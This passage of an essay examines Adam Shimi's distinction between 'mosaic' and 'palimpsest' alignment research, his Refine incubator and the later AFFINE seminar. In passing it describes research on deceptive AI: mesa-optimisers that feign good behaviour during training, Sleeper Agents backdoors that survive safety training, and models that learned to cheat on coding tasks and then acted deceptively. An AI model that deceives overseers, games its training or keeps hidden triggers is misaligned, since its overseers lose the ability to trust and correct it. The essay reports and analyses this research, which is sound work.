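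In 2025 ARC narrowed its aim to estimating a network's average output by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each for researchers to try to explain. These are tiny compared with a modern language model, so the work is still far from solving the 2021 problem.

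### Rewriting on purpose

Christiano explained in *My research methodology* (2021) that he alternates between inventing an algorithm for alignment and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. He wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejected an algorithm if he found a single plausible story of failure, even if he doubted that the story would happen. He also rejected algorithms that would leave their users unable to compete with people who used unsafe AI.

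He worked this way for speed, since it is often easier to think of one failure than to find out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

Christiano revises the failure stories too. In one objection to imitative generalization, an AI simulated the world in terms of atoms. He realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a weaker version of the objection still applied, in which the AI merely uses concepts that people don't share, so he went back to changing the algorithm. In a comment on the post, Shimi compared the method to the computer scientist Nancy Lynch's advice to alternate between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it.

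Shimi thought this habit of revision was a main reason Christiano is notoriously hard to read. Most of his posts go into details that matter for the latest revision but seem like nitpicking to anyone who hasn't absorbed the earlier ones. They don't give a self-contained, current account of his approach. Shimi also blamed the framing, which comes from theoretical computer science and is unfamiliar to many readers.

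The publication dates also lag behind Christiano's thinking. Replying to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, he recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions, yet the amplification paper came out that October. A reader who puts the works in date order can still see that later ones replace earlier ones, but may misjudge when and why Christiano changed his mind.

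### Byrnes, Hubinger and Kosoy

Steve Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it turns out to work like the human brain. He divides the brain into one part that learns from experience and another, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. A brain-like AI would also need suitable drives, so he wants to know how human social instincts produce kindness and which reward signals might do the same in a machine.

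Shimi first listed Byrnes's work as a mosaic. Byrnes objected in the comments that he had been rewriting the same ideas since he first became interested in the subject. He described his second post on neuroscience as a confused draft of material he had rewritten a couple of months before the comment, and he expected to rewrite it again. Shimi agreed and changed the label. He said he had originally chosen mosaic because Byrnes's agenda seemed much more explicit and precise than Christiano's.

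That was a mistake about the evidence, because a writer can write each draft clearly and still replace it with the next. Someone could have caught the mistake by comparing the early post with the later ones, without asking Byrnes. His recent work fits the new label. He sketched an account of social instincts in 2024 and returned to it in late 2025, distinguishing a reward for other people's happiness from a reward for their approval.

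Shimi did rely on knowing the author in Evan Hubinger's case. Hubinger co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which looks like a mosaic. The paper starts from the possibility that training produces a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal might differ from the one its designers trained it on. A model that understood this might behave well during training to keep its goal from being changed. Shimi nevertheless counted Hubinger's work as a palimpsest because, in his experience, Hubinger constantly revised his ideas and had changed how he framed several points in the paper, while staying focused on deception.

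Hubinger's later experiments are easier to read as additions to his 2019 argument than as replacements for it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had trained the deception in deliberately, the experiment tested whether it would last, not whether it would arise by itself. A 2025 Anthropic paper that Hubinger co-wrote came closer to testing whether deception arises by itself. It found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to behave deceptively in other settings.

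Shimi noticed that he had identified mosaics by naming particular works, but had found palimpsests hard to separate from everything their authors wrote. This makes the two lists hard to compare. A researcher's whole output will nearly always contain more revision than one finished paper, so Hubinger's label might change if Shimi looked only at *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Judging whole outputs also brings back the sorting of people that Shimi had wanted to avoid.

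Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act in a world too complex for it to model fully. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything it might observe, and it can go badly wrong if none of them is true. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, replaced these single distributions with sets of distributions. A hypothesis can then fix every even-numbered bit in a sequence at 0 and leave the others completely open. For a set K, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

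min E[U | π, μ], taken over all μ in K,

where U is its utility. In other words, it prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

Shimi placed this work between the two shapes. Most of the results fit the formalism, but he believed that Kosoy and Appel had reached many of them without planning to, and that their aim was vague. The claim about a vague aim is doubtful, since Kosoy had published a research agenda in 2018, two years before the first infra-Bayesian posts. Papers from 2024 and 2025 prove limits on how much an agent loses while learning to make decisions under this kind of uncertainty, and they look like planned extensions of the theory.

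The comparison with Wentworth is awkward for Shimi. He called natural abstraction a mosaic even though its definitions kept changing, and he called infra-Bayesianism a mixture even though the core of its formalism stayed the same.

Shimi also listed Stuart Armstrong's work as a palimpsest, without giving reasons. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers one of Armstrong's long-running questions, which is how an AI should extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, such as whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Years of work on one topic could take either shape, so supporting the label would require evidence about how the successive versions relate.

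Shimi reclassified one of the nine researchers after a single comment, and he based at least two of the placements partly on his impressions of how the researchers worked. The obvious check is to have several readers independently label the same sets of posts and see how often they agree.

### Whether readers prefer mosaics

Shimi thought the field was biased towards mosaics. Mosaics give readers a compact way to see a subject from the start, whereas palimpsests offer vague intuitions and half-finished arguments. Galenson had complained of a similar preference in art, business and science for masterpieces that seem to arrive complete.

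Shimi named four harms caused by the bias towards mosaics. Researchers suited to palimpsests feel anxious and inadequate when they try to write mosaics, and a lack of comments on their other work seems to confirm their fears. Commenters criticise a palimpsest for lacking a complete structure when its author was not trying to provide one. New ideas are at a disadvantage because few have a robust structure at first. And people keep unfinished work to themselves, so the field loses discussion that might have improved that work. Shimi also thought mosaics received little useful criticism, so the bias does not serve even them especially well.

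The harms he describes are plausible, but he offers little evidence for the bias. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had repeatedly encouraged people to post work in progress, but in his experience such posts still had not received many more votes or comments.

Shimi acknowledged Christiano as a clear exception, widely read and highly rated. But in 2020 he had complained that nobody talked about universality. The original post had no comments, and the forum copy had only a handful, mostly requests for clarification. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, however, drew 197 proposals in a prize contest that ARC ran soon afterwards. It is much more self-contained than the universality post, so perhaps readers mind missing context more than they mind revision. But ARC was also offering thousands of dollars per prize, which may explain the difference.

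A fair test would compare posts of the two shapes by the same author, on similar subjects and from around the same time. The people labelling the posts by shape should not see the votes. They should also rate clarity separately, because readers may be rewarding posts that are easier to follow. Votes alone wouldn't show misdirected feedback, so someone would have to read the comments and count how many addressed the idea and how many complained that it was incomplete. This would still miss unpublished posts, which two of Shimi's four problems concern. A survey could ask researchers what they had left in their drafts and why.

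### Telling repair from drift

Shimi expected palimpsests to get lost in details and tangents. His remedy was to redirect them regularly towards concrete applications.

Christiano's career suggests that this has a drawback. He moved towards applied work in 2016, and later said the move was a large part of why his views stopped changing so quickly. He credited working through a great many specific examples with making the problem clearer. An author can do that without building anything, and it may be enough to keep a palimpsest on course.

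An evaluator still can't tell from concrete examples whether the revisions are making progress. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a criterion for this around 1970, which Shimi's post does not use. Lakatos thought scientists protect the central assumptions of a research programme by adjusting the ideas around them. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known facts. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune near that position.

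Conceptual alignment research seldom makes predictions like that, so the criterion needs adapting. A reasonable substitute is to ask whether a revision helps with cases its author did not have in mind, and whether it still handles the cases where earlier versions failed. It is a sign of drift if a revision deals only with the latest objection, or succeeds by quietly giving up part of the original aim.

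By this standard, Christiano's line of work has made progress in describing the problem. The human simulator is a difficulty for whole families of proposals, including debate and amplification, which predate it. He has made much less progress on solutions, because each one met a new objection that he could not answer. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues also narrowed the aim by counting only clearly false answers to straightforward questions as failures. But they did this openly, and argued that solving the narrow problem might be enough to use AI safely.

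Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that the criterion has no time limit, since a programme can degenerate for years and then recover. An author can supply one, as the 2021 report did by expressing hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. But almost any year of honest work could satisfy the second alternative. ARC's 2025 target is stricter, because anyone can run both methods on the same small network and see which gives the better estimate.

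## Shimi's own research and the Refine incubator

Shimi wrote *Mosaic and Palimpsests* partly to explain why his own work was going badly. He concluded that he kept trying to build mosaics although his way of thinking suited palimpsests. He admired Flint's essay and the work of Wentworth and Garrabrant, often with some jealousy, and wanted to write something equally clean and final. So he took on huge, carefully structured projects, wore himself out trying to complete them, then found that the pieces didn't fit together. The places where they didn't fit were the interesting part, but he cared too much about structure to notice. He blamed the habit for his "unproductivity and misery", and admitted that he had been recommending productive mistakes to everyone else while avoiding them himself.

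He also thought that the ideas his colleagues used most were palimpsests, and that some were successive versions of one another. He published those ideas between 2021 and 2022, so readers can check this.

### What he kept and what he rewrote

In 2021 Shimi asked how anyone could work on a problem that had not appeared yet. He compared alignment to curing a disease that doesn't exist, with no patients to examine or test drugs on. Scientists test their models against the world, and engineers build something, watch it fail and repair it. Alignment researchers could do either only by analogy, because the powerful AI they worried about did not exist, and they might get only one attempt once it did. He concluded that they should borrow every way of producing knowledge they could find, which he called "epistemic strategies", and say explicitly which one they were using.

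His examples came from theoretical computer science. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, is fast in practice, although some inputs make it take exponentially long. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that a little random noise turns the bad inputs into easy ones. Shimi saw a similar pattern in the argument that most goals would lead a capable AI to protect itself and gather resources. Harmless goals exist but are rare, and small changes tend to make them harmful. The comparison also suggests that the argument could fail because people don't pick an AI's goals at random and might manage to aim for the rare harmless ones.

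In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (April 2022), Shimi kept the call for variety but gave a new reason for it. He would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, yet he thought the field was making progress, because people seldom solve a big problem with one correct insight. Copernicus's system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi reviewed seven lines of alignment research, giving his doubts about each and what he thought it had contributed. He doubted that brain-like AI would arrive before other kinds, for instance, but thought Byrnes had found a robust way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment.

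He also argued that the field needed variety more than cleverer people, since any one angle yields less and less new evidence. Shimi thought Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Poincaré but better at seeing what physicists' existing knowledge implied. In 2021 Shimi had been asking when an unusual argument counts as evidence. His later explanation of how a wrong idea can be useful answers a different question and doesn't replace his earlier answer.

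A commenter on *Productive Mistakes* agreed that worlds in which alignment goes well probably contain many different approaches, but doubted that deliberately increasing the variety would make things go well. In the commenter's view, variety should ideally follow from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way, and people who aim at variety directly may abandon principled thinking too early and end up with a lot of wacky ideas. The commenter also pointed out that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage really were garbage. Historians remember the exceptions, so Shimi's examples can't show how often a bad-looking idea turns out well. And an odd idea in the history of science counts as a success if it solved any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve a particular one.

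Two months later Shimi returned to the difficulties he had described in 2021. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) lists six assumptions that researchers in other fields can often rely on:

- The problem has limits, and you can estimate them.
- You can run experiments on the thing you are studying.
- You can safely try, fail and try again.
- You can predict a system's future behaviour by averaging over what it might do now.
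- You can study the system apart from the rest of the world.
- The system responds to interventions in a straightforward way.

Shimi thought all six were likely to fail for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The failures also make one another worse. For instance, waiting until such an AI exists to study it, as some people propose, is reckless if the first failure could leave no chance to try again. Shimi wanted people to argue for the assumptions they relied on instead of adopting them without noticing, but he did not insist that every reader agree with him.

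The second and third assumptions restate Shimi's 2021 worries about science and engineering, and the other four are mostly new. He called the list his current best model and expected it to change. He had already split one item in two while writing. A reader then complained that the last item, called "Newtonian", seemed to mix up two ideas: that complex systems are hard to predict, and that a strong optimiser will find another route if you block one. Shimi, who had asked for a better name, agreed that his description was still confusing.

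Shimi also had an abstraction of the whole alignment problem, which he called unbounded atomic optimisation. It describes AI systems that change the world with no known limit on their power ("unbounded") and without anyone being able to interrupt them ("atomic"). In April he told readers he was finishing a sequence of posts that would present an abstraction of the problem and argue for more pluralism. The idea was still unpublished by 12 July, and he explained in a footnote to the mosaic essay that he could release it now that he had stopped aiming for mosaics. *Levels of Pluralism* came out on 27 July and *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* two days later. This single case fits his diagnosis well.

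In September he labelled a post "Epistemic Status: Palimpsest". *Methodological Therapy* (2022) draws on interviews in which Shimi and two colleagues on Conjecture's epistemology team asked alignment researchers, including Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, what slowed them down. The most common answers were running experiments, formalizing intuitions, combining separate insights and proving theorems. Shimi replied that none of these was strictly necessary, since Einstein developed relativity without new experiments and Faraday worked out the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics. He suspected that researchers were following "cached methodologies", or rules about how to do research that they no longer recognized as rules. He proposed to uncover those rules in conversation with each researcher and offer alternatives from the history of science.

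A commenter objected that all of Shimi's historical examples used at least one of the four activities, so they show that researchers can skip some of the activities but not that they can skip all four. Shimi agreed and said he had meant only that no single activity is always required. This claim is much weaker, but it may still help someone who has spent a year on an unnecessary proof.

The label "palimpsest" only partly suits this series. Shimi kept changing the question, from how a field can know anything, to how it can benefit from errors, to what habits an individual researcher has picked up, but he rarely withdrew an earlier answer. He keeps the premise that researchers cannot simply test and repair a dangerous AI throughout, and in July he put three of his posts on a single reading list as current material. Someone who read the posts in date order, without knowing how he describes himself,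 would see that quite a lot of the series builds on earlier work.

### Refine

That reading list was for Refine, which Shimi ran from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He set out the design in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He wanted more researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and he thought existing programmes were unlikely to produce them. Most programmes paired newcomers with established researchers, who passed on their way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge. Newcomers who worked alone got almost no feedback. Many people also believed, wrongly in his view, that you had to read all the earlier literature or master mathematics and philosophy before contributing.

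Refine resembled a start-up incubator. The participants spent the first week on the history and philosophy of science, with *Mosaic and Palimpsests* among the readings, and the second on how people gain knowledge about alignment. For the next ten weeks they were to propose ideas and discuss each one with Shimi, covering its assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If an idea proved productive, the participant would pursue the questions it raised. Otherwise they would write it up and start on another. Shimi was the only mentor, and he meant to act as a generalist who could help with almost any approach without steering people towards his own.

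The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, from November 2022, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 against its aim. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

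He still thought Refine had done a lot of good. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many researchers and became more productive. Several established researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Others were critical, and some participants had already been working in alignment. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. People who have just spent three months together may rate the programme generously, and Refine had no comparison group.

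Shimi gave three explanations for the score. He had advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, the communities that already supplied most alignment researchers, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He had not selected hard enough for people who were ready to start at once, generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with working independently. The programme consisted mostly of feedback and discussion of two of his own ideas, unbounded atomic optimisation and epistemological vigilance. He now thought participants should have begun by looking for flaws in models of alignment and surveying a broad range of existing research.

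The last point is in tension with Refine's original design. Shimi had kept teaching to a minimum so that newcomers would not absorb other people's assumptions, but people who haven't seen the existing approaches can easily reinvent them. A quick tour of those approaches need not instill assumptions in the way he feared a long apprenticeship would.

The commenter had worried that people who aimed for variety would produce wild and unprincipled ideas. At Refine, the two participants who settled on research ideas stayed close to familiar ones. With so few people, this hardly refutes the worry, but it suggests that getting any real variety may be the harder part.

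In May 2024 a commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi called it a bit harsh to judge the programme only by whether participants found genuinely new directions. The commenter thought that even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce one, and that success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which seems optimistic for three months, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether people seemed well on their way to something promising. That is a more sensible question to ask a few weeks after a programme ends, though the answers would reflect the tastes of the researchers whose influence Refine was meant to reduce.

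We can't judge the distinction between mosaics and palimpsests from the score or the criticism of it. The essay was one reading in a single week, and Shimi never divided the participants by the shape of their work or encouraged some to write mosaics and others palimpsests. He was also measuring how different their agendas were, and work of either shape can be original or familiar, so he would have had no more reason to believe in the two shapes even if all five had succeeded.

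Shimi decided against a second cohort. He thought that other programmes were training researchers well, and that producing new researchers was a way of leaving the next generation to answer the hard question of what they should do. He preferred to work on that question with his own team.

### How fast an iterative thinker can mature

Refine was also a kind of answer to his open question of how to speed up palimpsests, which mattered because he then believed that powerful AI might arrive within 5 to 15 years. Participants spent ten weeks proposing and criticising ideas, and held their first "blog post day" by 13 August, within the first two weeks. By his account, some of them got better at iterating. But a schedule like that favours ideas whose value is clear early, and the author of a palimpsest often can't yet express the idea behind it.

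In 2026 the organisers of AFFINE, an alignment seminar, tried nearly the opposite, bringing thirty participants together for a month and asking for no output. They too wanted people to find new ways of framing the problem, and they thought that demands for quick results got in the way. They argued that in a field without settled foundations, the only reliable way to produce something presentable in a few months is to accept an existing frame too early.

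Refine had one mentor for five people. AFFINE had 19 mentors, including Linda Linsefors from the Refine cohort, though some were there for only part of the month. Even so, the participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to advertise topics they could explain, on the theory that teaching an idea forces you to reorganise it. At first they didn't believe that nobody was judging their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them the goal was to think about ambitious theory and look in the right sort of direction.

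A month later the participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers warned against taking the numbers too seriously. Participants can rate a programme highly even if none of them found a new frame, as Refine's leaving survey shows, and AFFINE set no target that it could have failed to meet. Shimi's 0 out of 5 was harsh, but other people could at least learn from it what had not worked.

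AFFINE's organisers also gave a reason to care about this kind of thinking that was less pressing in 2022. AI models have become very good at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, such as coding and technical mathematics. The organisers expect models to lag behind at finding the right questions, and research to depend increasingly on people who can find them. If they are right, AI could soon fill in much of a mosaic once somebody has laid down its structure, but the revision that comes before would still take people a long time. A month is too short to tell whether AFFINE speeds up that revision.

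### From epistemology to methods

Shimi later renamed his blog "For Methods", in opposition to Paul Feyerabend's 1975 book *Against Method*. He agreed with Feyerabend that scientists have no single correct method, but not that "anything goes". He had previously described the blog's subject as epistemology, but now he wanted to study the methods people use to solve problems, in cooking and animation as well as physics, with epistemology as a possible explanation of why they work.

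He outlined a theory in a later post, *A Methodologist's Apology*. Most problems are too complicated to solve by brute calculation, so people take shortcuts, and a shortcut works only if the world has some regularity it can exploit. You can cook a good stew without scales because the exact proportions hardly matter, but the same habit will ruin a cake. He took this idea largely from the philosopher Mark Wilson. It would explain why brilliant physicists so often fail in other fields, where the regularities their methods rely on are missing.

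This looks like a revision of his work from 2021 and 2022. The six assumptions in *Epistemological Vigilance* are regularities of this kind, and Shimi had argued that alignment lacks all of them. He can now also explain why a successful method stops working when applied to alignment, whereas earlier he had mostly warned that it could. He acknowledged that he was still far from a full theory. His account will remain hard to test until he can identify a regularity before seeing whether the method succeeds.

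In the same post he remarked in passing that alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years", alongside complaints about nutrition and the decay of institutions. He did not argue for the claim. The ten years must include 2022, when he thought the field was making progress. He may have changed his mind about the work, or he may have been using a different standard, since in 2022 he gave credit for useful failures and in the later post he was listing problems that people had failed to solve.

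Recent work by ARC counts against the later judgement. Its researchers have developed fairly general methods for the kind of estimation it made its target in 2025, and one of them saw faster theoretical progress that year than at any time since 2022. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on cheating showed that a fault in training can still lead to the sort of behaviour that Hubinger and his co-authors warned about in 2019. This gives Shimi's remark some support, although the finding itself counts as progress by Shimi's 2022 standard.

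Other people in the field have become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article still describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives a rough guess that the work is 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time. Nobody can measure such a percentage, but the guess allows for real progress that is still too slow, which Shimi's remark does not.
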